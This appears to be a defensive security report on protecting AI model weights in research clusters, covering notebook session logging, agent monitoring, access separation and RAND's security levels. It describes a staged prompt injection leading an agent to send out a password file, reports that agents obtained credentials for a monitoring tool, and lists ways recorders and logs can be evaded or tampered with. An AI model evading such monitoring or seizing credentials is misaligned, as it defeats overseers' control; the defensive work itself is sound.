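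Researchers could instead save their work more often, as training jobs do with checkpoints. This helps less with exploratory work, where a researcher may have built up dozens of variables by hand and would need time to recreate them.

Researchers can also submit long calculations as batch jobs. A reply in the 12-hour thread recommends this, and CERN's notebook service requires it. Staff there told Gianfranco, in *Jupyter lost connection with CERNBox after 24 hours*, that the service stops idle sessions after about six hours and supports only interactive use, because other CERN services handle long jobs better. On Google's Workbench, a scheduled notebook run goes ahead even if the user's instance is shut down. But some platforms have no batch system. Fornax, for example, has no job scheduler yet.

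For those cases, a temporary exemption is much safer than turning culling off. Fornax users can ask for a session to stay alive for a set time, such as 3 hours and 45 minutes or two days, and can see how much time remains. No session can last longer than 48 hours. A staff member told Christina that this limit was a "safety mechanism" and that test users hadn't needed more. Code Ocean lets administrators allow an extension of up to five days (7,200 minutes), which ends with the session.

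JupyterHub's culler has no option to exempt individual users. In *JupyterHub Disable Culling for a Specific User*, a two-hour limit kept interrupting a university researcher's 10-to-12-hour workflow. The administrator was willing to help but didn't know how to exempt one person, and a respondent suggested modifying the culler or writing a new one.

Suppose that on Tuesday at 16:00 in the example week, the researcher asks for a 12-hour exemption for one overnight run. With a one-hour idle limit, the server stops at about 5:00 on Wednesday instead of 17:00 on Tuesday, and the week's total rises from 40 live hours to 52. If the administrator had instead turned off culling for the run and forgotten to turn it back on, the server would be live for 168 hours that week and every week after.

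## Can anyone reconstruct what was typed in a session?

Shutting down a notebook server clears its memory, including some of the evidence of what happened in the session. An investigator may then have little more than a notebook file and a storage log showing that a shared role read a checkpoint. To find out who typed what, they need records that the operator kept outside the session.

### What a batch job and a session leave behind

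A well-run batch job leaves enough of a record for someone else to repeat it. Milligan notes that the scheduler gives the job a lasting identifier. The operator can store the commit (the exact version of the code), the container image and the submitted configuration with that identifier. The record is incomplete only if the job downloads more code while it runs.

A saved notebook is weaker evidence, because users can run its cells in any order and then edit or delete them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub had not run in linear order. The kernel numbers each execution, but a cell shows only its latest number. If a saved notebook has two cells numbered 1 and 4, executions 2 and 3 could have been earlier runs of the cell now numbered 4, perhaps with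 different code, or runs of cells the user has since deleted.

Terminal commands leave no reviewed source code. The shell usually saves them to a history file, but the user can edit that file or turn history off.

Software can make the notebook file more reliable. *FlowBook* (2026) enforces reproducibility as cells run, adding a median of 26 milliseconds per cell. Few people would notice the delay, because Jupyter takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to run even a trivial cell. Peak memory use rose by a median of 4.8%, but by 57% at the 95th percentile, which could matter to a researcher with a large model loaded. FlowBook is designed for researchers who want repeatable results, but an intruder could use the terminal instead.

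### Five places to keep a record

Suppose an intruder reaches a researcher's notebook server through the browser. They download a checkpoint from S3 in a notebook cell, then open the browser terminal and run a program that uploads the file to an outside server. The table shows what five kinds of record would contain.

| Record | Download in a cell | Upload from the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook kernel messages | The cell's code | Nothing |
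| SSH recording | Nothing | Nothing, because the intruder used the browser |
| Operating system auditing | The connection to S3 and the new file | The program, its arguments and the connection |
| Network log | Addresses, time and amount of data | Addresses, time and amount of data |
| Storage access log | The role, the file and the time | Nothing |

### Notebook kernel messages

When a user runs a cell, the browser sends a message through the notebook server to the kernel. According to Jupyter's message specification, the message contains the code and a header with a session identifier, a username and the date. A log of these messages is the closest thing to a transcript of a notebook session.

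In 2017, Jupyter had no setting to log all the code users sent to the kernel. Elgridly (2017) asked for one in *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel* because auditors wanted to know what users were doing with US government data. A Jupyter developer suggested two ways to build it. A second program could listen to the kernel, which normally broadcasts the code it receives, but that program would have to detect every new kernel. The operator could instead add logging to the notebook server, but this would miss code sent to the kernel by other routes. Jupyter also allows "silent" requests, for which the kernel keeps no history and broadcasts no output.

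The standard logs contain far less. In *Audit user activity*, a 2023 thread on Jupyter's forum, an administrator whose security team wanted to see users' commands found only web requests in the logs. JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* lists one kind of event, the starting or stopping of a user's server. JupyterHub warns that even this is "not a complete record", since it omits stops caused by machine failure.

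### Recording a terminal

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a US supercomputing centre, began recording SSH sessions in about 2009. Several thousand researchers had shell accounts there, and a later presentation, Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation*, describes the problem as "No clear idea what our users are really doing". Encryption hid SSH sessions from the centre's network monitors, so staff modified the SSH server to record the text there, where it is unencrypted.

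*Instrumented SSH* (Campbell and Lant, 2009) describes a modified SSH server that copied keystrokes and responses to a separate machine, which searched them for signs of an attack. To limit the load, the server stopped copying after 15 to 20 lines of output without any input. It also stopped after 1,024 bytes if a channel without a terminal seemed to carry binary data. Under these sensible limits, it would have recorded the command that copied a checkpoint but almost none of the checkpoint itself.

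The recordings exposed several break-ins that Campbell and Lant believe NERSC would otherwise have missed. In March 2009, for instance, intruders used a researcher's account to try to gain higher privileges and spread through a cluster. Attackers had also been starting shells in a way that avoided ordinary logs, and the first version of the recorder missed those shells until staff fixed it. Campbell and Lant give no detection rate or measured slowdown.

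Recording SSH sessions suits devboxes better than notebooks, since a notebook's browser terminal doesn't use SSH. It also captures only what passes through the connection. If a coding agent on the devbox runs fifty commands and prints a two-line summary, the SSH record contains the summary but not the commands.

### Operating system auditing

The operating system's kernel handles every file access, network connection and program start, however the user connected. Linux's built-in audit system, auditd, can record these events. Newer tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small, checked programs into the kernel to record them. *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* (Wilson, 2020) proposed this for compute nodes on supercomputers, which operators often monitor less closely than login nodes.

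The best recent measurements of recording overhead are in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026). Recording one kind of event in one container with eBPF increased processor time by 0.69% in a test that made 50,000 web connections, 7.89% in one that wrote 50,000 files, and 0.45% in one that started 50,000 programs.

Tools that keep a fuller record added more overhead and often lost data. eAudit, which records 81 kinds of system call (a program's requests to the kernel), lost no records and added 5.9% overhead in the network test and 12% in the file test. Four tools that also build a graph of how events are connected lost 90% to 100% of their records in most of the tests. Ordinary notebook use would produce fewer events than these tests did, but a job that reads millions of small files might overload the same tools.

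auditd has another drawback on a shared platform, because it doesn't record which container an event came from. An administrator in *Audit user activity* ran into this problem. If every pod runs as user ID 1000, the user field doesn't separate people either. An open-source tool from Sysdig did show container names and terminal commands, but it missed shell commands that the administrator ran from notebook cells.

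Even a complete audit wouldn't contain the Python code in a cell. When the intruder in the example downloads the checkpoint, the notebook's kernel is already running, so no new program starts. The audit shows a connection and a new file, and an investigator has to infer what code ran.

### Monitoring the network at computing centres

In *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) divides attacks on Jupyter into ransomware, data theft, misconfiguration and the misuse of processors for mining. Cao drew on publicly reported attacks and on problems that NCSA and its partners had found, and reproduced one attack that used a Jupyter token. Cao proposes two tools, a network monitor for Jupyter and a recorder inside the notebook's kernel that logs users' commands. Cao tests neither, so the paper gives no detection rate or measured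 slowdown, but Cao warns that monitoring could slow scientific work unacceptably.

Encryption is the main obstacle to the network monitor. Jupyter sends code over WebSocket, a protocol for long two-way connections, and the connection to the browser is usually encrypted. Zeek, a widely used network monitor, was only beginning to interpret WebSocket when Cao wrote. On a typical JupyterHub, a monitor could read the messages after the proxy decrypts them, because JupyterHub doesn't encrypt its internal traffic by default. Turning on internal encryption to stop eavesdroppers would also prevent the monitor from reading the messages.

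The amount of traffic is another difficulty. In a talk on the taxonomy, Cao put the capacity of NCSA's link at 400 gigabits per second and the number of security notices at 100,000 a day, more than one every second. People can review only a small share of those notices.

Other centres have monitored traffic without trying to read commands. *Cray EX40 (Chicoma) Cluster Intrusion Detection Project* describes three months of recording at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff analysed a copy of the cluster's external traffic, so the analysis did not slow the cluster. *HiPer* (Tamma, Narang and colleagues, 2025) combines Zeek with monitoring on the machines and reports that an enterprise has deployed the system.

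Elgridly reported in 2020 that their team also ended up watching the network, and that it had satisfied its auditors by setting alerts for large outbound transfers and, in some cases, confining transfers to a private network. This is practical where large uploads are rare. Machine learning teams routinely move datasets and checkpoints between storage systems, so an alert based on size alone would go off constantly unless the operator excluded approved destinations. A thief could also stay below the limit by copying slowly. A one-terabyte checkpoint copied over 30 days comes to about 33 gigabytes a day.

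### Whose name is in the storage log?

Storage logs are the most direct evidence that somebody read a checkpoint. On AWS, CloudTrail records reads of individual files only if an administrator turns that logging on. If twelve researchers' notebooks use the same role, and the log shows that the role read a checkpoint at 02:10, the log doesn't identify which researcher was using it. AWS's *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022) acknowledges that administrators frequently share roles this way and that doing so leaves a gap in their auditing.

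Giving each person a separate role closes the gap and helps isolate users from each other. A team that keeps a shared role can use the sourceIdentity setting, which adds the user's SageMaker profile name to the log. Red Canary, a security company, demonstrates that the name persists when the user switches roles. According to AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*, the name also carries over into training jobs. If a researcher starts a job under a broader role to read a checkpoint, the log can therefore still show who started it.

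The setting doesn't work in shared spaces, where several people use one environment, and it doesn't cover requests made with other credentials, such as an old personal key in the home directory. In *using sourceIdentity in new Sagemaker studio instead of Sagemaker classic*, a developer reports that the `sourceIdentity` field disappeared from the logs after a move to the newer Studio. One report doesn't establish a general fault, but an administrator should check a real log entry before relying on the setting.

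Labels can also identify the environment instead of the person. For SageMaker notebook instances that share a role, AWS suggests a script that gives each notebook its own session name. On EKS, AWS can label temporary credentials with session tags that include the pod's name. JupyterHub normally puts the username in the pod name, so an investigator could match the credentials to one user's pod.

A newer option passes the user's own identity to the storage service. AWS News Feed's *Simplify access control and auditing for Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2025) describes a feature that logs individual users' actions without requiring a role per user, and supports training jobs that continue in the background. AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* shows how to connect it to S3 Access Grants, which issues credentials for particular data. The administrator would also need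 to remove the shared role's right to read the checkpoint bucket. Otherwise, code could use the role to read the bucket directly, and the log would show only the role's name.

All these methods identify an account or an environment, so a log entry with a researcher's name doesn't prove that the researcher read the file. A thief or an AI agent in the same session could have read it.

### Commands from coding agents

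Records of an agent's work can include the reason for a command as well as the command, because the agent receives its instructions as text. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses eBPF to capture both. The tool reads the agent's exchanges with its language model inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption, and records what the agent and any programs it starts do on the machine. It then links the exchanges to the actions by timing, by which program started which, and by matching text such as filenames.

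Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with and without it. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. In a separate test, they led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model identified the sequence as an attack. They staged only one attack and reported no false-alarm rate, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on a busy cluster.

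Interest in the problem grew in autumn 2026. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks which of an agent's processes use which files, *ExecWeave* (2026) connects records from several software layers, and *AgentLoupe* (2026) labels agents' activity inside the operating system's kernel.

Some agent tools keep their own logs. jupyter-mcp-server, which connects AI assistants to notebooks, can record each piece of code that an agent runs. But Datalayer's *Hooks & Observability* notes that the tool's trace keeps only the first 200 characters. A long cell could begin with ordinary imports and read a checkpoint further down, where the trace would miss it.

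### Records that a user can alter

A contributor to *Audit user activity* argues that Jupyter Server's logs aren't suitable for an audit, because users can change the software that produces them. The contributor recommends recording at the operating system level and denying users root access. NERSC's design adds protection by storing the record on another machine with stricter access rules. The session must also have no way to obtain that machine's credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools.

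Operating system records are harder to falsify, but it is still possible. Houssel and colleagues found that 69% of Linux system calls take information from memory that the calling program controls. With some recording methods, a program can change a filename in that memory after the recording tool reads it but before the kernel uses it, so the log shows a harmless file. Recording later, at the kernel's own security checks, largely avoids this.

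Tamper-evident logs use cryptography to reveal later changes, although they can't restore what somebody deleted. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents one such system. *Right to History* (2026) criticises two existing tools that check agents' actions, because neither leaves a tamper-evident record of what the agents actually ran.

An operator also has to decide what happens when recording fails. At NERSC, the SSH server discarded the data and let the user continue. Datalayer also lets agents continue, and logs an error each time. This keeps research going during a fault, but an intruder who can block the recorder can keep working unrecorded. NERSC's servers sent regular signals to the monitoring machine, so staff could at least notice when a server stopped sending them.

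### Privacy

Campbell and Lant call the capture of passwords and other sensitive data "perhaps the most controversial aspect" of NERSC's project. The recorder could easily capture a password typed to log in to another institution's computer. In response, NERSC showed users a notice at login, restricted access to the recordings, and offered an option to discard whatever the user typed after a prompt such as "Password:". Campbell and Lant concede that the option misses prompts with different wording.

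These replies address the concern about secrets better than the concern about surveillance. A full recording also captures mistakes, private messages and the length of lunch breaks, and a notice gives employees little choice if their job requires the cluster. An operator could reduce the intrusion by recording only sessions that can read protected checkpoints, and by requiring a stated reason and a second person's agreement before anyone opens a recording.

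Attackers can also target the recordings. After the Fireworks breaches, passwords in Cursor's records of coding agents led to a tampered extension. Sharing records for research adds to the risk, and Cao lists anonymising Jupyter logs as a problem that still needs study.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, in place of an agent's full inputs and outputs. An investigator can hash a suspected command and look for a match, but can't recover an unknown command from its hash. An operator could instead encrypt the full text and give the key to a small group outside the research team, which would keep the evidence while making casual reading difficult.

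## How can exploratory work be kept apart from checkpoints?

Session records help an investigator find out who copied a checkpoint after the fact. An operator can prevent more thefts by blocking most sessions from reading protected checkpoints. For the researcher with the 30-day devbox, this means the devbox no longer runs under the training jobs' identity. The researcher would then use protected checkpoints only through submitted jobs or short, approved sessions.

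### Sorting models and data

An operator first has to decide which files need protection. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, recommends classifying access by the harm it could do in the wrong hands. In their example, anyone in the company may read public data, groups with a business purpose may read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data.

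On a research cluster, published datasets and open models would go in the lowest class, small experimental models in the middle and the strongest models' checkpoints at the top. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, offers a possible boundary for the top class by counting weights as dangerous if the model is more capable than those available today. On that definition, a checkpoint that needs protection this year may not need it next year, so the protected class can stay small. A company might still protect an older model for commercial reasons.

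The classification also has to cover copies. A compressed or fine-tuned version of a protected model may be nearly as valuable as the original, while an early checkpoint from the same training run may be harmless, so sorting by project name alone would misclassify both.

### A separate identity, zone and account

The administrator gives the devbox a new identity that can use public data, small models and a scratch bucket, and keeps the old identity for the training jobs. On the devbox, the administrator must also unmount any file system that holds protected checkpoints and remove any old keys from the home directory.

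On Kubernetes, exploratory pods need their own namespace too, because anyone who can create pods in a namespace can use every service account there. The Kubernetes documentation also recommends keeping pods with powerful rights off machines that run less trusted pods. Administrators can do this with taints, which are markers on a machine that block any pod without a matching setting. A researcher who writes their own pod configuration could add that setting, so the cluster has to reject pods that have it in exploratory namespaces.

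Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, describes a similar separation of Google's own machines. The scheduler tries to place four classes of workload in separate pools of machines, and the most critical workloads never share a machine with anything less critical. This limits the damage if somebody breaks out of a container through a kernel flaw such as CopyFail. Google says it avoids wasting hardware this way, but a research cluster with a few very large training runs has less freedom to rearrange work, so researchers may wait for a GPU in the exploratory pool while GPUs in the protected pool sit idle.

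Network rules should stop exploratory pods from connecting to protected storage or training pods. A notebook that can connect to a training program's debugging port may be able to read whatever the program has loaded.

The strictest option is to give exploratory work its own cloud account. Broad default roles then do less harm, because a notebook that can read every bucket in its account can read only exploratory ones, unless a bucket in another account has a rule granting it access. According to AWS, a user can assign a role only to a service in the same account, so a researcher couldn't directly start a job in the exploratory account under the training account's role. An administrator can still set up access between the accounts, and doing so carelessly would expose checkpoints to notebooks again. Two accounts also mean two sets of permissions to maintain.

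### Starting a job without holding its identity

Researchers doing exploratory work still need to train and test protected models. If they had PassRole for the training role, they could assign that role to a new notebook as well as to a job. AWS lets an administrator limit PassRole to approved roles and to a particular service. But SageMaker runs both notebooks and training jobs, so those limits alone don't stop researchers from assigning the training role to a notebook.

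A submission service can solve this by being the only thing allowed to assign the training role. It might work like this:

1. The researcher saves the training code in a repository and asks the service to run a particular commit with a particular configuration.
2. The service checks that the researcher belongs to the project and that a colleague has approved the commit.
3. The service builds a container image from that commit and starts the job in the training zone.
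4. The job reads the protected checkpoint and saves new checkpoints in protected storage. It writes metrics, plots and other small results to a separate folder.
5. An export program checks the size and format of the results and copies them to the researcher's scratch bucket.

The service, not the researcher, must choose the job's role and output location. In an AWS code sample, the person starting a SageMaker job sets both. A researcher who could choose the output location could make the job save a whole model to scratch space. The service should also run the approved commit rather than a script in scratch space, which somebody could edit after the review.

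### How a submitted job can leak a checkpoint

In this design, the researcher never holds the training role, but their code runs under it. A training script could open a protected checkpoint and write a copy to its results folder. The separation therefore works only to the extent that somebody checks the submitted code or the output files.

Cloud services have sometimes made this leak worse. In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* reported that anyone with permission to create custom training jobs on Google's Vertex AI could gain access to all of a project's storage, because the jobs ran under a Google-managed account with broad rights. Google has since fixed this.

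Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, reported a related problem with Ray clusters on Vertex AI. A user with a read-only role could open a root shell on a cluster's main machine and obtain a token with read and write access to storage. Google told them the service was "working as intended". Their employer, XM Cyber, sells products that look for such attack paths, but the finding is still a good reason to test what a read-only role allows before giving it to exploratory users.

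To control this risk in its own systems, Google builds the programs for most of its production jobs from peer-reviewed source code. It considers this particularly important for jobs that can access sensitive data. Google concedes that the rule can slow down new projects and experiments, and it lets some work that doesn't involve sensitive data go ahead unreviewed. A lab could similarly let researchers run anything they liked in an exploratory environment, but require a review before their code touched a protected checkpoint.

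Research code is harder to review than a finished product because researchers may change it every few minutes, too often for a colleague to keep up. Reviewers can also miss a few lines that hide weights in a metrics file, or a malicious package that the code installs. A team could instead review a training program once and let researchers change only its settings, such as the learning rate. This works if the settings are plain numbers, but a setting that names a Python file to load would let in unreviewed code.

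Cutting off a job's network access blocks many of the other ways data could leave it. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) explains that SageMaker training containers have internet access by default. With network isolation turned on, they can't call any outside service, including S3, and have no AWS credentials. SageMaker downloads the inputs and uploads the outputs for them. The machines in a large job can still communicate with each other.

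A malicious package in an isolated job couldn't send a checkpoint to an outside server, but it could copy the checkpoint into the job's output folder, and SageMaker would upload it with the other output. AWS doesn't describe any check on the contents of output files, so the operator would have to add one.

Even a simple size limit on exports would slow a theft. Suppose the export program lets through 100 megabytes per job and a researcher runs 50 jobs a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to get a one-terabyte checkpoint out, compared with about 13 minutes for a direct copy. The limit must cover job logs too, because a script can print weights as text.

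A thief with several stolen accounts could extract data faster, and a limit on output size does little to protect small secrets such as a model's design. The thief could also submit a job that runs the protected model on chosen prompts and returns the answers as ordinary text. Checks on outputs make it much harder to steal a whole model, but they don't prevent every misuse.

### Rights for three identities

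The table gives possible rights for the running example. "Training job" means a job on a protected model. Jobs on small models can run with the same rights as an exploratory session.

| Identity | Public data | Scratch space | Small-model checkpoints | Protected checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory session | Read | Read, write and delete | Read and write | None |
| Training job | Read | Read | Read | Read existing files and add new ones |
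| Approved debugging session | Read | Read | Read | Read one run's files for two hours |

The scratch column is the easiest to get wrong. If a training job could write to scratch space or small-model checkpoint storage, its code could leave a copy of a protected checkpoint there for the exploratory session to collect. The training job can't delete or overwrite protected checkpoints, so a mistyped path does less damage. A separate program can remove old checkpoints.

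The debugging session is for tasks that require a person to open a checkpoint, such as finding which layer of a model is producing invalid numbers. It should run in a new environment, because if the administrator gave the existing devbox checkpoint access for two hours, an intruder or a malicious package already there would get it too.

If the researcher needs three debugging sessions in a 30-day month, they have interactive access to protected checkpoints for 6 hours instead of 720.

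These figures measure time, not the chance of theft. At 10 gigabits per second, a two-hour session is long enough to copy nine terabytes. A dishonest researcher can wait for the next approval, and an intruder who controls a researcher's laptop may be able to do the same. The training jobs also keep their access for as long as they run.

### When only a live shell will do

Suppose a training run on 512 GPUs stops making progress after nine days, with no error message. Restarting from the last checkpoint may clear the fault only temporarily, so an engineer wants to examine the processes while they are stuck. Google Cloud acknowledges that training jobs can get stuck without any visible logs or metrics. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker provides model training container access for debugging purposes* (2023) lists diagnosing a stuck job as one use for a feature that opens a shell inside a training container.

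On Vertex AI, an engineer can open a browser terminal on each machine in a running job. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, the terminal uses the same service account as the training code. The engineer therefore gets all of the job's rights, rather than the narrower ones in the table's last row.

To open a terminal in a colleague's job, the engineer needs permission to create jobs and, if the job has a custom service account, permission to act as that account. With both permissions, the engineer could also start a new job under the account at any time, so an administrator should grant them only for the debugging session.

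The terminal closes when the job ends, and files saved only in the container disappear. This automatic limit is useful, but it also means that some of the evidence is lost when a job crashes. Google suggests adding code that keeps a failed job running for an hour. For the stuck run, that would use 512 GPU-hours, and the job would keep its access to checkpoints throughout.

AWS lets an administrator stop users from turning on remote debugging for SageMaker jobs. The rule has to cover both new jobs and updates to existing ones, because a user can turn debugging on later. AWS can also log the commands and responses in a debugging session and limit how long the session lasts. One of its sample policies restricts users to training containers but lets them connect to any training job, so an administrator who approves access to one run should name that run in the policy.

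Remote debugging doesn't work when a SageMaker job has network isolation turned on, so an operator has to choose between blocking the job's outbound calls and letting an engineer into it. One compromise is to isolate jobs on protected models and try to reproduce any failure in a second job without isolation, using random weights. This would reproduce many networking faults, but not those that depend on the real weights.

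On Kubernetes, an engineer can open a shell in a running container or add a temporary container, called an ephemeral container, to an existing pod. Kubernetes' *KEP-277* proposed ephemeral containers for troubleshooting, and they are useful when the training image lacks debugging tools. Kubernetes permissions can control who opens a shell in a pod, but not which commands they run there.

Kubernetes (2026) published one engineer's recommendations for filling that gap with a gateway. An engineer who needs access sends a request to a broker, which approves it automatically or passes it to a person. The broker then adds the engineer to a group with debugging rights and can issue a short-lived credential (30 minutes in the example). The gateway limits the session to one namespace or one pod and closes it automatically. It can also restrict the engineer to approved commands, but this achieves little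 if those commands include a general-purpose program such as Python.

Even read access to the Kubernetes resource nodes/proxy can bypass the gateway, because it lets its holder run commands in every pod on a machine. Kubernetes warns that these requests don't appear in the audit log.

### Second approvers and emergencies

Most Google staff have no shell access to production machines. They use tools called safe proxies, which require a second person to approve risky commands. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still use shells, but they need another person's authorisation. Temporary membership of a privileged role typically lasts less than a day.

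Smaller companies can do this too. GitLab's *Teleport Administration* describes how the software company's engineers request access to sensitive systems such as production databases. A manager must approve the request, the access lasts 12 hours, and staff can replay the session later. With 12-hour approvals, the researcher's three sessions would give 36 hours of access a month instead of six.

GitLab uses Teleport, a commercial access gateway that can also require a second person to watch a session. Teleport's *Joining Sessions* describes how this works. The session doesn't start until the required observer has joined. If a company requires a second login factor for each session, Teleport asks the observer to confirm their presence every 30 seconds and disconnects them after 60 seconds without a response. The session then ends or pauses, depending on the settings.

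Teleport also requires approval for file transfers in these sessions, but only for those made with its own transfer feature. If the network allows it, an engineer with a shell could send a checkpoint out with another program, and the observer would have to recognise the command and stop the session in time. Observing the researcher's three sessions would also take six hours of a colleague's time each month, or 600 hours for 100 such researchers.

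Automatic approval takes less of reviewers' time. Google Cloud offers temporary access with up to two levels of approval, and lets a program approve requests by checking them against a ticket system. But if a researcher's devbox can create tickets, an intruder or AI agent on it might be able to create the ticket that justifies its own request.

A run can also fail overnight, when nobody is available to approve access. Barrett and colleagues describe "breakglass" access, which bypasses the normal permission checks in an emergency. At Google, the user's own team usually reviews its use afterwards, because colleagues are best placed to notice somebody repeatedly opening a resource they don't need. This review can discourage misuse but can't recover a stolen checkpoint. For protected checkpoints, it would be safer to have an approver on call in another time zone and reserve breakglass access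 for failures of the approval system.

The Kubernetes recommendations warn that temporary exceptions tend to become routine. Google audits emergency access partly to find out which new tools would make it unnecessary. For the stuck run, a tool could return a stack trace from every machine as text, showing which function each process was running. The engineer could then often find the fault without opening a shell.

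### Does research need the weights?

Some researchers would object that they can't do their work without direct access to the weights. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, is the clearest example. A researcher might record the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) at one layer, change some of them, see how the answer changes and decide what to try next. Submitting a job for review at each step would be very slow. A smaller model isn't always a good substitute, because it may not show the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

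Redwood Research argues that most other research could go through a training interface instead. Its example is Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines. Tinker trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The user's program can ask Tinker's servers to:

- create a LoRA for a chosen model;
- run examples through the model and calculate how to change the LoRA to reduce a loss, a number defined by the user that measures the model's error;
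- apply those changes;
- generate text with the new LoRA;
- download the LoRA.

The original model stays on the servers, and users can't run arbitrary code there. This avoids much of the problem with submitted jobs. Researchers can rewrite the training method as often as they like without review, because that code runs in the exploratory environment and never accesses the protected weights.

According to Redwood Research, these operations are enough for most common training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The interface could also train all of a model's weights, but the servers would then lose the efficiency of combining several users' LoRA training. A company that built its own version could leave out the download option.

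Other research needs closer access to a model, but not necessarily a dangerous one. Redwood Research says pre-training research mostly uses small models, and that engineers who make models run faster can usually work with early checkpoints. Research on quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, may need the final model. Redwood Research agrees that interpretability is the main exception.

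Redwood Research bases its argument on judgement rather than a survey. It estimates that 90% of the fine-tuning researchers at leading AI developers run scripts on machines with access to model weights, but calls this an "informed guess". It also received early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and permission to use its name in the launch announcement. It doesn't know whether an interface would be slower overall than direct access, since sending each request over the network adds delay but processing several users' requests together may save time.

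A researcher could still attack a training interface's servers, although Redwood Research thinks these would be much easier to defend than a system in which researchers hold the weights. A researcher could also secretly fine-tune a model to behave badly, and it isn't clear whether monitoring could reliably detect this. But the company could at least log every request, which is hard to guarantee when researchers run models themselves.

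Redwood Research's case is strongest for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where researchers mostly change the data, the rewards and the training method. Tinker already supports this work, so a developer that gives all its fine-tuning researchers direct access to weights should have a specific reason, such as speed. The objection is stronger for interpretability and for faults in the training system itself, because someone must be able to repair the machines that run the interface.

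An interface could support some interpretability research by recording activations on its servers, but the recordings can be very large. If each activation consists of 10,000 two-byte numbers, a study that used 500 million activations would produce 10 terabytes of data, ten times the size of the one-terabyte checkpoint. An export limit high enough for this data would also let the checkpoint through, so researchers would have to keep the activations in the protected zone and analyse them there.

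Redwood Research argues that even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, removing it from the rest would be a big win, because security staff could concentrate on the few who kept it. Attackers would probably concentrate on those few as well, so their sessions would need stricter controls than an ordinary devbox has, such as dedicated machines without internet access.

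## What do security standards and AI developers ask of research environments?

If a few researchers keep direct access to protected checkpoints, an operator has to decide how many to allow and how they should work. RAND, a US research organisation, has published detailed answers, and a group of security specialists is turning RAND's strictest level into a draft standard. Neither document is binding. Developers also describe their own security in public, but few outsiders can check these descriptions.

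### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of security, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop a certain class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide to how much protection a company gets for its effort, and warns that they are not a standard.

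| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main limits on people who work with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and a log shows which account used it |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights stay on servers, and users connect through the internal network with a hardware security key |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of weights, no persistent access, and caps on the number of people |
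| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage that accepts only simple requests |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network (except for production use) and supervised access for everyone |

The 30-day devbox would already fail at level 2. That level lets the whole development team use the weights, but each person must confirm sensitive actions with a hardware key, either every time or whenever about 60 seconds have passed since the last confirmation. The devbox reads the checkpoint bucket with its workload identity, so its researcher never confirms access with a hardware key. A researcher following the rule might need to press the key every minute or so during an afternoon of debugging.

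Level 2 also requires a record of every sensitive interaction, in a system that nobody can edit. A storage log could show that a notebook read a checkpoint, but not what the researcher then did with the weights in memory.

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. The rules that matter most for researchers therefore begin at level 3.

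### Working with weights without being able to copy them

At level 3, even authorised users are not allowed to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, which can include a research environment. The machines that hold them don't run anything less secure. RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work with the weights.

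The first is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For fine-tuning, one function could run inputs through the model and return the results of its last layer. Another could take gradients, which show how those results should change, and pass them back through the model. This resembles the training interface that Redwood Research recommends, but RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that accepts any loss and returns its value. Tinker's users define their own loss, so a company that built a similar service would need to restrict what the loss can be calculated from.

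Researchers could also run any code they like beside the weights, as long as very little data can leave. RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. A notebook on that server could print plenty of text but only about four 100-kilobyte plots an hour.

The third option is an isolated network with no outside connections, where researchers can do anything they want with the weights. Guards or other controls stop people from carrying electronic devices in or out of the room. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

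Level 3 therefore doesn't ban notebooks, since researchers could work interactively all day in the second or third of these settings. But RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability research fits none of the three, because it gives users full access to the weights.

RAND would allow up to 100 people to run code under an output limit, up to 50 to use an isolated network and up to 20 to copy the weights. Each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. The caps are based on judgement rather than measurement. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

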